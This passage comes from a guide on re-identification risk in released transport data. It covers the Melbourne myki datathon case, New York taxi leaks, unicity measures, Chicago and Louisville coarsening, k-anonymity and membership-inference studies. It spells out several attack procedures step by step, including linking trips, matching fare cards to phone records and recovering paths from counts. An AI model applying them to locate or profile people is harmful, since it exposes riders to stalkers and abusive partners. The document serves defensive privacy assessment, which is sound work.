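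Pandurangan recommends giving each card number a random code or encrypting it with a secret key. An outsider cannot reverse a random code, but the authority then needs to guard the table that matches codes to cards. To test the codes, the authority can give the file, the format of the card numbers and a description of the method to a colleague who did not build the codes, and ask them to recover ten card numbers.

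### Passengers without a code

The taxi file contained no code for passengers, but outsiders still identified some of them. In September 2014 Anthony Tockar, a graduate student at Northwestern University, searched for press photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. Many showed the medallion number and came with a time and place. When Tockar found the matching trip in the file, he could see its destination and fare. The actor Bradley Cooper, for instance, had gone to Greenwich Village and paid $10.50.

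Gawker repeated the exercise with the archives of photo agencies. Some time stamps were off by an hour and some captions gave only "Manhattan" as the location, so the reporter had to work by elimination. Both searches found several stars who had apparently left no tip. But the database shows a tip of zero for most passengers who paid in cash, as these stars had, so nobody could tell whether they had tipped. Even when an attacker finds the right trip, errors in the record can lead to a false conclusion about the passenger.

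Salinger Privacy's *Bradley Cooper's taxi ride* (2015) points out that better codes would have prevented these matches but not all matches, because the locations alone can identify passengers. The blog post *Anyone Interested in Data Anonymization or Differential Privacy Should Read This* (2014) quotes Tockar's demonstration of how this works. He took every pick-up outside a strip club between midnight and 6 a.m. and mapped the drop-offs. Where several clustered together, he inferred a frequent customer, and the coordinates were precise enough to narrow that person's home to a handful of possibilities.

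Daniel Barth-Jones, a Columbia University epidemiologist who defends research on de-identified health records, objected that a few cases among 173 million rides "couldn't possibly form any meaningful basis of evidence" about the risk to ordinary passengers, Constellation Research reports. He is right that anecdotes about celebrities don't measure how many passengers are at risk, but they do show that the method works for anyone whose cab somebody noticed, not only people photographed by paparazzi.

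*40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified* (toddwschneider, 2015) replaced coordinates with census tracts and pick-up times with the hour, and still found that four trips in ten matched no other. Someone who already knows a passenger's start, destination and hour would learn little more from the matching record than the fare and the exact minute. The risk is greater when a person's start and hour together fit only one trip, because the record then reveals the destination. It is greater still when trip records are linked, because finding one trip reveals all the others linked to it.

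### Measuring unicity

Unicity is the share of people who are the only match for a given number of known times and places. To measure it for two known taps, an analyst does the following:

1. Take one card and draw two of its taps at random.
2. Search the whole file for cards that have both taps.
3. If only the original card has them, count it as unique.
4. Repeat for every card, and divide the number of unique cards by the total.

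The colleague who saw the invented rider board at Mill Lane and leave the hospital could search the same way, looking for codes that appear in both the 23 boardings at Mill Lane that quarter-hour and the 38 at the hospital that evening. If K7Q2 is the only match, the colleague has found the rider's other trips.

Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, cite the best-known result, a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. Four random times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a set of mobile-phone records. But phones and fare cards produce different records, and the fullest evidence on cards comes from Melbourne.

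In July 2018 Public Transport Victoria (PTV), which ran the state's myki smart card, supplied the data for the Melbourne Datathon, a contest to find new uses for a dataset. The data covered 1.8 billion taps made with 15.1 million cards over three years. Each tap had a card code, a stop or vehicle, the time to the second and one of about 70 card types. More than 190 teams took part. The contest website included the line "you can do what you like with the data", and the organisers made the full file available through a public link.

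Three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne followed the link and reported what they found in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2019). They first looked at the codes and saw, without trying to reverse them, that they were not random. For example, the highest 180,000 codes all belonged to cards first used after 1 May 2018, so a code gave a hint of its card's age.

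The researchers then looked for their own cards in the data. People who register a myki card can see its last six months of taps online, to the second. One researcher took the time of a single tap from his account and found 48 cards that had touched a reader somewhere at that moment. Adding a second tap left only his own card, even though both taps were in the rush hour. For a colleague, one tap matched 59 cards and two matched only his own.

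### The fellow traveller and the member of parliament

Attackers who find their own card in the data can use it to find other people, because people who board together tap at the same stop at almost the same moment. Culnane and colleagues listed every card that had touched on at the same stop within five seconds of two researchers' own cards over about 18 months. One list had 2,106 entries and the other 8,591, but only 38 and 363 cards, respectively, appeared twice or more. The card that appeared third most often on the longer list was a child's, which strongly suggested a family member.

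A single shared trip can be enough to identify a rider. One researcher had left an evening seminar with an acquaintance, Peter Tonoli, and caught the same tram. Four cards in the file matched that trip. The researchers ruled out two because they were concession cards and a third because it had hardly been used, which did not fit a regular commuter. The fourth was used regularly to travel to and from the station near Tonoli's home, and he confirmed his card's expiry date. He also agreed to be named. The same search would work for a former partner, or for someone who shared a tram ride after a single date. A new card would not have helped Tonoli, because the file already held his old trips.

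Culnane and colleagues used Twitter to identify a stranger. Anthony Carbines, a member of the state parliament, often posted about his train journeys, and he also agreed to serve as an example. State members have their own card type, and only two such cards had ever been used at the station beside his office, one of them just once and the other for commuting. The researchers then collected 18 of his posts about trains, and each matched a journey on the commuter's card, usually to within ten minutes.

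The special card type made the search quicker but was not necessary. According to three of the posts, Carbines was at one station on a day in March 2016, at another on a day in May 2016, and at his own station before 7 a.m. on a day in May 2018. No other card of any type matched all three.

Culnane and colleagues also measured unicity for the whole network, using the taps that riders made when boarding in one week of 2017. They assumed that the attacker knew the stop:

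| Time known to the nearest | Taps known | Cards that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | Nearly 80% |
| Five minutes | 2 | More than 60% |
| Hour | 3 | More than 50% |
| Hour | 4 | More than 60% |
| Day | 3 | Almost 30% |

Rounding the times helps, but an attacker can make up for much of the lost precision by learning another tap or two. The day figure is the most striking, since the attacker knows only that a rider used three particular stops on three particular dates. Dates alone singled out nobody. The figures also understate the risk to regular riders, because many cards had only one or two taps that week and the researchers kept them in the total even when they had too few taps for the test.

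Unicity also varies widely between stops, which the average doesn't show. Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national research agency, analysed the file for the state's privacy regulator. It found that two taps, with their stops and their times to the nearest ten minutes, were unique in 61.9 per cent of cases, but in 9.8 per cent for trips involving the five busiest city-centre stations. An authority should therefore publish unicity separately for its quiet stops, where fewer riders share the same stops and times.

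### An impact assessment that did not test anything

PTV had considered the risk before it released the file. Its January 2018 impact assessment, quoted in OVIC's *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), said that an attacker would need "basically a travel diary" to find someone, and that even then the card would be "very difficult to distinguish from other cards with similar travel patterns". Nobody checked this on the file, though PTV could have done so by searching for two taps from an employee's card.

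The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) found other faults. The assessment stated, without giving reasons, that the data contained no personal information, and so left blank the parts of the form on privacy risks. It described a platform that a contractor would run, but contestants received the files themselves. In the following months the planned release grew from one year of data to three and gained the card types, but PTV did not reassess it. PTV still treated the assessment as its permission to publish. It also believed that the state's Department of Premier and Cabinet was supervising the organisers, while the department thought PTV had dealt with the risks.

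A contestant raised the alarm in September 2018 after finding a friend's trips. PTV and the department investigated and concluded that the risk was not significant, partly because the file was classed as anonymous in the impact assessment. Victoria Police rated the danger to officers and politicians as low or minimal. The organisers took the file down after the contest, but it stayed on one contestant's blog until January 2019.

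OVIC ruled that PTV had broken the state's privacy law twice, by disclosing personal information for a purpose that riders would not expect and by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it. PTV disagreed, and made four arguments:

- The taps described its service, not people. OVIC replied that they did both, since a tap shows where somebody was.
- Several people may share a card. Each tap still records one person's journey, according to OVIC.
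- Nobody could identify a rider from the file alone. OVIC accepted that an attacker needed outside facts, but held that the law takes those into account when they are reasonably available.
- Nobody could be certain of a match. OVIC relied on the two groups of experts, who had found people with a high degree of confidence.

PTV's third argument is the most serious, but it is not a good one because the outside facts were easy to get. PTV's own website supplied them to every registered cardholder, and others came from Twitter or from having once shared a tram with someone. The Department of Transport, which had absorbed PTV, still rejects the finding, although OVIC's *Information Commissioner investigates breach of myki users' privacy* notes that the department agreed to carry out the compliance notice. The notice required written rules for releasing data, staff training and progress reports.

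OVIC accepted part of the blame because its predecessor had written the form that PTV used, and it has since published fuller guidance. For codes, OVIC prefers random numbers but also accepts a standard hash function. Given the New York case, an authority should use a hash only if it adds a secret key.

### Relinking trips after deleting the code

In Melbourne, finding one trip gave an attacker all the others, so the obvious remedy is to delete the card code and release single trips. Bike-app projects do this, and so did the Los Angeles scooter rules. But people repeat themselves, and an analyst may be able to put their trips back together. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, built a method that uses nothing except the trips:

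1. Join trips that continue one another. Divide the city into squares 200 metres wide. If one trip ends in a square and a single trip leaves it within the next few hours, with no other arrivals around that time, assume that the same person made both.
2. Look for homes, using the same daily pattern as with card taps. Treat a square as a possible home if a trip starts there between six and ten in the morning or ends there between six in the evening and midnight, and no other does so at about the same time.
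3. Group the trips that start or end at the same home. If a trip touches two possible homes, assign it to the one whose other trips follow the most similar route. Separate any trips that overlap in time, because nobody can make two at once.
4. Merge groups that share unusual places.

For the last step, Ströbl and Kapp borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the telling words in a document. The weight of a place for a group of trips is

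weight = (share of the group's visits that are to this place) × log(number of groups ÷ (1 + number of groups that visit it)).

Suppose there are 100 groups. A railway station that 60 groups visit gets a logarithm of 0.49, and a house that only two visit gets 3.51, so a visit to the house counts about seven times as much. The method can therefore connect the trips someone makes from their own flat with those they make from a partner's.

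Ströbl and Kapp tested re-identification on two sets of GPS tracks whose true owners they knew. In Berlin, 74 volunteers, mainly students, recorded 1,186 usable trips in two weeks of autumn 2022. In Beijing, 73 people, many of them Microsoft employees, recorded 5,101 trips in 2008. The researchers imagined an attacker who knows four random times and places from one person's trips and collects every group of trips that contains one of those points.

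They measured the result with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated as 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the collected trips that belong to the person and R is the share of the person's trips that the attacker collects. The median F-score across people was 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing. The four known points reveal up to four trips, so an attacker who linked no other trips would score up to about 0.4 for someone with the average number of trips in Berlin, and up to about 0.1 in Beijing. The method roughly doubled that score in Berlin and nearly tripled it in Beijing.

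Some people were far more exposed than the median person. For the most exposed quarter in Berlin, the attacker would typically collect 19 trips for a person who had made 21, and 18 of those collected were right. In Beijing, the attacker would typically collect 97 trips for a person who had made 113, and 75 were right. The number of trips people made had no clear influence on their risk. People who went to places that few others visited were easier to find, but this explained only 14 per cent of the variation in Beijing, and the effect was not statistically significant in Berlin.

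Many cycling and running apps let users cut off the beginning and end of each trip. SimRa does too, but it cuts nothing by default. Ströbl and Kapp removed a random 100 to 300 metres from both ends of every trip and ran the attack again. The median score fell by 0.15 in Berlin, a modest improvement, but rose by 0.045 in Beijing, so the cut gave no protection there. When they enlarged the squares to 500 metres, as an attacker who knew about the cut might do, the attack did worse overall, and the benefit of cutting shrank in Berlin.

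An authority cannot assume that cutting off the ends of trips stops someone from linking one person's trips, because a trip that starts 200 metres from home still starts in the same neighbourhood every morning. Doing so does hide the front door from someone who looks at a single trip, and it hides the clinic that a patient entered, so an authority can still justify it.

The main reason for caution about these results is the small samples. With 74 people spread over Berlin, a square often has only one departure in a morning. If 100,000 people contributed, most central squares would have many, and the rule about homes would discard them. Ströbl and Kapp reply that their volunteers shared campuses and offices, which made them harder to tell apart than a random sample of residents. They also see their method as a starting point that others will improve. Neither argument has been tested on a large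 file. An authority with such a file could run the test, because it holds the true codes and can check the attack's results against them.

The experiment also gives some support to the privacy experts in the Los Angeles scooter dispute, because it shows that trips can be linked without an identifier. However, the volunteers recorded everyday travel of all kinds, while most scooter customers ride only now and then, so their trips contain fewer routines that could be used to link them.

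### Matching two datasets

The most ambitious test is whether somebody with a second large file could match its records to the authority's, person by person. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, using one week of data from Singapore in 2011. One file held 71 million taps from 3.3 million fare cards. The other, from the phone company Singtel, held 485 million calls and text messages by 2.8 million customers, each with a time and the position of the nearest antenna.

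The researchers compared cards and phones by two rules. A tap and a call counted as a match if they happened within ten minutes and 500 metres of each other for somebody walking to or from a stop, or within five minutes and two kilometres for somebody on board. If a tap and a call were close in time but too far apart to come from one person, that counted as an alibi, and the researchers ruled out that pairing of card and phone. They then paired each card with the phone that had the most matches and no alibi. The search took about 40 hours on an ordinary server.

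Nobody could tell the researchers which pairs were right, so they estimated the success rate. They asked how likely it was that no stranger's phone would match a card as often as its owner's phone did. If q is the chance that one random phone does so, and there are n phones, that likelihood is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 2.8 million phones, q has to be tiny. At one in a million, the right phone beats all the others only about 6 per cent of the time, and at one in ten million about 75 per cent. Each further match makes a coincidence less likely, which is why the rates climb with the length of the record:

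| Estimated success (%) | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cards and phones | 8 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Regular riders, 30 to 49 taps a week | 17 | 37 | 48 | 55 |
| The same, leaving out little-used phones | 22 | 49 | 63 | 72 |

Only the first column is based on a full set of observations, and Kondor and colleagues extrapolated the others from it. The figures also assume that the card's owner appears in the phone data. Singtel had a little over 45 per cent of the market, so after four weeks it could expect to match perhaps a quarter of all regular riders, not 55 per cent. For customers of its rivals, the method would find no match or the wrong person.

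Other assumptions make the estimate too low for today. The 2011 phone records showed a position only when somebody called or sent a text. Kondor and colleagues calculated that with about one position an hour, which apps easily collect, the rate for people who make two or three trips a day would be 14 per cent after one week and over 92 per cent after four weeks. With two positions an hour, it would reach almost 90 per cent in two weeks. Location brokers hold such files, and a phone's track usually reveals a home address. A broker who obtained coded taps could therefore link many of them to households without help from the transport authority.

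Planners also have a legitimate interest in such matches. Tap records begin at the stop, so a joined file could show how far riders walk to it, or how often they drive instead. Kondor and colleagues expect matching to benefit urban planning and improve services, and call for more work on how to achieve this without harming the people in the data.

An authority seldom has access to a phone company's records, but it can run a small test with volunteers. Suppose 20 employees agree to export a month of their phones' location history, and an analyst who doesn't know which cards are theirs tries to find them in the coded taps. If the analyst finds 12, the rate is 60 per cent, although with so few people the true figure could be between about 36 and 81 per cent. Even 36 per cent would show that the file is not anonymous.

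### From a unique record to a named person

A high unicity score does not mean anybody has identified the riders. The 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues measured uniqueness but named nobody, and critics stressed this. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, had argued that press reports exaggerate what such research finds. In ITIF's *Meet New “De-Identification Deniers”* (2014), Castro accepts that removing identifiers sometimes fails, but rejects the claim that it must always fail. Narayanan and Felten answer that no method is known to work for location data, and that the likely attackers include spouses and neighbours, who already know where a person goes.

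Barth-Jones (2015), in *How Anonymous Is Anonymity?*, distinguishes between being unique in a sample, being unique in the population and being identifiable. The difference matters when a file covers only some people. If five cards in a city share the same two taps and the authority releases a random tenth of all cards, there is about a one-in-three chance that exactly one of the five is in the release. An attacker looking for one of those five riders would then see a single match and may feel sure of it, but would be right only one time in five. This uncertainty protects people in location panels and app samples, but it did not protect riders in Melbourne, where the file held most of the cards in use.

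A rider can also be harmed without being unique in the data. If four cards match what an attacker knows, and all four go to the same dialysis clinic three times a week, the attacker learns about the rider's health without knowing which card is hers. Culnane and colleagues make this point about small groups in general. Unicity does not measure this risk, so an authority should also check what the cards in small matching groups have in common.

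In the Melbourne case, researchers correctly identified a friend and a politician, which refutes the objection that nobody gets identified in practice. The case does not show how many riders a real attacker would find. Researchers and one contestant made the known matches by looking for people they knew or people who had posted about their travel. OVIC listed people with a motive, such as violent spouses and parents in custody disputes, as plausible attackers.

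The risk depends heavily on who gets the file. Suppose each person knows two recent trips made by each of 50 acquaintances, with times to the nearest ten minutes. If ten analysts at a consultancy receive the Melbourne data, they know such facts about at most 500 riders and, at Data61's rate of 62 per cent, could re-identify about 310 of them. If the authority publishes the file, all 50 of each rider's acquaintances can search for that rider. A contract that forbids the analysts to search for individuals reduces the risk further, and OVIC criticised PTV for not imposing one. For its 2016 public release, Sydney's transport authority took the safer course of publishing only counts, with random noise added.

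The risk also changes with time. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) argue in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* that released data become easier to re-identify, because techniques improve, other datasets appear and nobody can take a release back. In Melbourne, however, one method of re-identification stopped working. Registered riders can see only six months of their own taps online, so by August 2019 they could no longer look up trips from the period the file covers. OVIC waited until then to tell the public about the problem, to avoid teaching attackers the method. A stalker with an old diary, or anyone with a politician's old posts, can still use the file to re-identify a rider.

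## Coarsening and grouping records before release

An authority that can identify riders in its own trip file should remove detail before passing the file on. The usual methods are rounding times, replacing exact points with zones, blurring or dropping rare trips, and publishing counts instead of trips. None of these needs special software, and an official can explain each one to riders in a sentence. But they also remove detail that planners use, mostly in quiet districts and late at night, when trips are few and easy to pick out.

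### Chicago's ride-hailing trips

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report every trip. The City of Chicago collects details such as when the driver reached the pick-up point and how much the trip paid. In April 2019 it began to publish a reduced version. The City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Opens the Books on Transportation Network Provider Data* (2019) gives one general reason for the reductions, the privacy of the people and companies in the data. In practice they work like this:

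| Field | What the public sees | What this conceals | What a planner can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end times | Nearest 15 minutes | The minute, which a neighbour might have noted | Which train a passenger had just left |
| Start and end places | Census tract | The building | Which side of a hospital needs a pick-up bay |
| Fare | Nearest $2.50 | A sum that would match a receipt | The exact price of a trip |
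| Tip | Nearest $1 | The same | Small differences in tipping |
| Rare trips | One of 77 larger "community areas" | A journey that few others made | The neighbourhood within the area |
| Company | Nothing | Each company's share of the market | Which company serves which district |
| Driver and vehicle | Nothing | A driver's whole day | How far cars drive empty between trips |

An exact fare can make a trip easy to identify. If an expense claim shows $23.47 for a ride on 4 March, few rides that day will have cost exactly that, but many will appear in the file as $22.50 once fares are rounded. The City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* (2025) lists the same rounding for trips since January 2025.

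The rule for rare trips has the largest effect. When two or fewer trips run between the same two tracts in the same quarter-hour, Chicago removes both tracts and gives only the community areas, according to *Ride-Hailing Data Suppression and Exclusion Strategies Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* (Mucci and Erhardt, 2022). The city has 866 tracts, which makes about 72 million combinations of start, end and quarter-hour each day. Passengers made about 243,555 trips a day in September 2026, according to *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, so a trip away from the busiest routes is often the only one in its combination.

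Mucci and Erhardt examined weekday trips from November 2018 to February 2020. The city had removed the census tracts from 20 per cent of trips, all within Chicago, and from another 5 per cent that crossed the city boundary. It had removed them from more than half of pick-ups on the south and west sides, where incomes tend to be lower. It also removed them more often at night.

Researchers often delete rows with missing tracts, which distorts their results. Suppose a downtown district and a south-side district each have 1,000 pick-ups, and the city removes the tracts from 10 per cent of the first and 60 per cent of the second. An analyst who deletes those rows counts 900 and 400, and concludes that the south side uses ride-hailing less than half as much. The analyst could avoid this by counting pick-ups by community area, which the city still publishes. Community areas are detailed enough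 for comparing districts but not for choosing a street for a night bus stop.

Planners have still found the data useful. *New data allows an initial look at ride hailing in Chicago*, which the regional planning agency CMAP published in May 2019, reports that rides to and from the region's poorer districts were longer and more often shared than other rides. The agency also wanted more complete data and coverage beyond the city.

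Mucci and Erhardt describe no minimum number of trips for the larger areas, so a 4 a.m. trip between two outlying areas may be the only such trip in the file. Someone who saw the passenger leave could then learn which of the 77 areas she went to, though not which building.

### Taxis, bikes and scooters

Chicago's taxi data treat times and places in the same way but keep a constant code for each taxi. In *Chicago's Public Taxi Data*, the software developer Todd Schneider tested how much this code could reveal. He called a trip identifiable if it was the only pick-up or drop-off in a community area within an hour. Only 0.7 per cent of trips met this test, but 66 per cent of taxis had made at least one, and those taxis made nearly 98 per cent of all trips. Anyone who had noted a taxi's real number on an identifiable trip could follow that taxi through the rest of the file. Schneider conceded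 that finding the real numbers might be impractical, but he did not think it far-fetched given the spread of cameras and computer vision. Overall, he approved of Chicago's compromise.

New York removed the codes from its taxi data but kept more detail about time. Until mid-2016 the city published the coordinates of each taxi pick-up and drop-off, which had helped outsiders identify passengers in the 2014 release. It now gives only the taxi zone for each end of a trip, but it still gives times to the second and does nothing to hide rare trips. Someone who sees a colleague get into a cab at 17:42 can look for trips that left that zone in that minute. If there is only one, its record shows the zone where the colleague got out.

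Zones protect people unequally. Schneider also broke down his 2015 count of unique New York taxi trips by area and hour. Only 14 per cent of trips from around Penn Station were unique, compared with 87 per cent from Brooklyn and 91 per cent from the Bronx. Between 4 and 6 a.m. the citywide figure was over 70 per cent. The figures would be lower for taxi zones, which are larger than tracts. A city therefore has to choose between New York's approach, which exposes a passenger in the Bronx at dawn, and Chicago's, which protects such passengers by making their trips harder for planners to see.

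Citi Bike, New York's bike-share scheme, revealed more about its riders than the taxi files did. Until early 2021 it published each rental's start and end stations, the times to the second, the bike number and, for annual members, the year of birth and gender. Birth year and gender made it possible to link some members' trips. Suppose 40 members regularly use one small station, and only one is a woman born in 1961. A neighbour who knows her age can find all her rentals from that station, although the file contains no account number. Researchers had used the same fields to study why fewer women than men cycled, which they can no longer do with the public files. The operator could meet much of that need by publishing monthly counts of men and women at each station.

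Louisville, Kentucky, moves rare scooter trips instead of removing detail from them. Michael Schnuerle, then the city's chief data officer, explains the method in *Dockless Open Data*. The city rounds positions to a grid of roughly 100 by 80 metres. If four or fewer trips connect two squares, it shifts both ends at random by up to about 400 metres, which affects about a third of trips. Readers of the file can't tell which trips have moved. The releases compare as follows:

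| Release | Place | Time | Codes and personal fields | Rare trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago ride-hailing | Census tract | 15 minutes | None | Larger area shown |
| Chicago taxis | Census tract | 15 minutes | Taxi code | Larger area shown |
| New York taxis, since mid-2016 | Taxi zone | Second | None | Published as they are |
| Citi Bike, until early 2021 | Station | Second | Bike number, birth year, gender | Published as they are |
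| Louisville scooters | 100-metre grid | 15 minutes | None | Moved at random |

A data owner can also conceal which city and dates a file covers. A Japanese company did this when it released the movements of 100,000 people, grouped into 500-metre squares and half-hour intervals. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) describes how researchers identified the real city and dates by comparing the crowds in the file with known population patterns. They did not name anyone, but once the real locations are known, an attacker can begin to look for people's homes.

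### k-anonymity in ten trips

The thresholds in Chicago and Louisville are versions of a rule that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002. A release is k-anonymous if every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on chosen fields, normally those that an outsider might already know. Take ten invented ride-hailing trips from one week:

| Trip | Rider | Day | Pick-up | Drop-off |
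|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Monday | Mill Lane, 08:02 | Station Square |
| 2 | B | Monday | Mill Road, 08:05 | College |
| 3 | C | Tuesday | Mill Lane, 08:09 | Hospital |
| 4 | D | Thursday | Mill Road, 08:13 | Station Square |
| 5 | E | Monday | Elm Park, 09:01 | Dialysis clinic |
| 6 | F | Wednesday | Elm Court, 09:04 | Dialysis clinic |
| 7 | G | Friday | Elm Park, 09:10 | Dialysis clinic |
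| 8 | H | Monday | Quay Street, 18:03 | Chapel Road |
| 9 | H | Wednesday | Quay Street, 18:06 | Chapel Road |
| 10 | H | Friday | Quay Street, 18:12 | Station Square |

Anyone who knows the pick-up street and minute can find any of these trips. Before release, the company removes the rider and the day, replaces the street with a district and rounds the time down to the quarter-hour:

| District | Time | Trips | Drop-offs |
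|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 08:00 | 4 | Station Square twice, College, Hospital |
| Elm | 09:00 | 3 | Dialysis clinic three times |
| Quay | 18:00 | 3 | Chapel Road twice, Station Square |

The smallest group has three trips, so the release is 3-anonymous. The rule works for the Mill group, where a neighbour who saw C leave at about eight finds four trips to three places and can't tell which was C's.

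Grouping fails for the Elm group because all three trips went to the same clinic, so a neighbour who saw F leave learns that she goes there. The company can fix this by requiring several different destinations in each group, or by replacing the clinic with its district in the records.

The Quay group would pass that stricter test because it has two destinations, but H made all three trips. Anyone who knows that she takes a car at about six can see where she went that week. To prevent this, the company has to count riders instead of trips.

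Louisville's rule counts trips, not riders, and it adds up all trips between two squares regardless of day or hour. A commuter who rides from home to her office five times therefore passes the threshold on her own, and the city leaves the locations of her trips unchanged. The city cannot count riders because it has no rider codes, but the scooter company holds the accounts and could do so before it reports. This is less of a problem in Chicago because one passenger can hardly make three trips between the same tracts in a quarter-hour.

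### Recovering paths from counts

Counts contain no individual rows, so an attacker has no record to match. Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, showed that an attacker can sometimes rebuild the rows. They used phone records from a large Chinese city, one file with a week of data on 100,000 customers of a mobile network and another with two weeks on 15,500 users of an app. They reduced both to the number of people at each phone mast in each half-hour, then tried to recover the individual paths:

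1. Turn the counts back into points. If a mast had three people, write it down three times.
2. Link the points from midnight to 6 a.m. on the assumption that people stay where they are. Among all ways of joining one half-hour's points to the next, choose the one with the smallest total distance.
3. Link the daytime points in the same way, but first predict each person's next position by assuming that they keep moving in the same direction at the same speed.
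4. Join each path to the next day's path with the most similar mix of places.

For the last step, Xu and colleagues measured how mixed a path's places are by their entropy H, and compared two paths a and b by

G = H(a and b combined) − (H(a) + H(b)) ÷ 2.

G is 0 if both paths divide their time equally between Mill Lane and the hospital, and 1 if they have no place in common.

The attack placed people correctly 91 per cent of the time in the app data and 73 per cent in the network data. App users produced 76 per cent of their records at a single mast on average, so assuming they never left it would already be right about that often. In the network data the equivalent figure was 36 per cent, about half the attack's accuracy.

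Xu and colleagues expected coarser counts to protect people better, but that happened only in part:

| Network data | Positions correct (%) | Paths unique by their two commonest places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mast sectors, half-hours | 73 | 95 |
| Districts of about 100 masts, half-hours | 89 | 62 |
| Mast sectors, three-hour periods | 82 | 98 |

Larger areas or longer periods make people's movements more predictable, so the attack recovers more of each path. Larger areas do make it harder to tell whose path it is, but longer periods do not. The number of people mattered more. Accuracy fell from 99 per cent with 1,000 people to about 50 per cent with 100,000, and Xu and colleagues do not reconcile this with their main result of 73 per cent. A later team rebuilt the attack and tested it on public data. *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024) confirms that counts can reveal paths but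 suggests that the original accuracy was too optimistic.

The attack also needs a fixed set of people who all appear somewhere in every half-hour, which transport counts rarely provide. Xu and colleagues met this condition by filling the gaps in their phone records. A bus passenger might appear at one stop at 07:52 and nowhere again until 08:14, while other people board in between. Boarding counts therefore give the attacker much less to link, but a location panel's hourly counts of people in each district come close to the data Xu and colleagues used.

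### Finding out whether someone is in the counts

Membership inference is a narrower attack. An attacker who already knows something about a person's movements tries to find out whether the counts include that person. This matters if the counts cover a sensitive group, such as holders of a disability pass.

Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested this on four weeks of Oyster card records from March 2010. They took the 10,000 cards with the most trips, drew groups of different sizes from them, and counted each group's riders at each of 582 stations in each hour. For 150 target riders, they trained software on groups with and without the target, then asked it about new groups. On their scoring scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives approximate scores when the attacker uses the best of four programs for each target:

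| What the attacker knows | 100 riders | 1,000 riders | 9,500 riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trips of 1,100 riders, including the target, in the same week | 0.8 | 0.6 | Not tested |
| Earlier counts for the same groups, and whether the target was in each | Over 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier counts for other groups, and whether the target was in each | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Larger groups protected riders when the membership changed from week to week. When it stayed the same, even a group of 9,500 gave no protection, because commuters repeat their journeys and the attacker had learned what the group's data looked like with the target in it. An attacker rarely has that knowledge, because it takes dozens of old tables and a list of who was in each. San Francisco taxis, whose movements depend on their customers, were much harder to detect.

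The attack also weakened when the counts covered less time. For groups of 1,000 whose earlier counts the attacker knew, the score was 0.99 with a week of counts, 0.97 with a single Monday and 0.80 with a single Saturday.

Companies and practitioners dismissed such attacks because the attacker needed the individual trips of many other people. Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, removed that requirement. Despite the title, their attacker still knows some of the target's visits, perhaps from social media. The attacker makes up everyone else:

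1. From the published counts, estimate which places and hours are busy and how many visits an average person makes.
2. Generate thousands of artificial people who fit those estimates and move among neighbouring places.
3. Form artificial groups in pairs that differ in one member. One group includes the target's known visits and the other has an artificial person in that place.
4. Train a program to tell the two apart, and apply it to the real counts.

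Researchers tested an attack that uses a table of counts to work out whether a target is in the group counted. They ran it on groups of 1,000 people, using a month of phone records from a Latin American city and a week of located tweets from Milan. With exact counts, the score was at least 0.99 on both datasets. Part of the attack needs no software. For example, if the target was at the hospital at 9 a.m. and the table shows nobody there at that time, the target isn't in the group.

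The scores stayed above 0.9 after the researchers removed every count of one. Removing every count of five or less brought them below 0.55 but also deleted 99 per cent of the phone table's non-zero entries. When the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits, the score on the phone data was 0.84, even though the researchers had removed counts of one and added a little random noise. The attack was much weaker if the attacker knew the places but not the times, and it did little better than guessing when the researchers added stronger noise that covered a person's whole day.

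Later attacks need little computing or target different kinds of release. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) describes one that adds up the published counts at the places and hours the target visited, and concludes that the target is in the data if the total passes a threshold. *Learning to Attack* (2025) uses earlier and later releases of repeatedly published data to infer locations that a single release hides. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (2026) reports membership attacks with up to 98.5 per cent accuracy on software that generates artificial trips.

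### Group size and time bins

Practitioners can still object that the tests favour the attacker, because half of the test groups contain the target. Suppose a table covers 1,000 people from a city of 100,000, and an attack detects 90 per cent of members but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 members and 9,900 other people, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. A flag would be more reliable for an attacker who already had reason to suspect that a neighbour was in the table.

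Being included in a dataset is often no secret. Appearing in a table of everyone who used the London Underground reveals only that a person used the Underground. Appearing in the same table for disability passes reveals that the person has a disability, and that table covers far fewer people. An authority should therefore set a higher minimum for counts by fare type than for total boardings. It also has to check that withheld counts can't be worked out by subtraction. If a table shows 23 boardings at Mill Lane and 21 at full fare, anyone can work out that the withheld count for discounted fares is two.

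Advice to use larger groups and longer time bins mixes several methods. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that a table covering fewer days is safer, but that doesn't show whether wider bins are. Xu and colleagues tested wider bins and recovered more of each path. Monthly averages by hour merge several days into one figure, which neither study tested.

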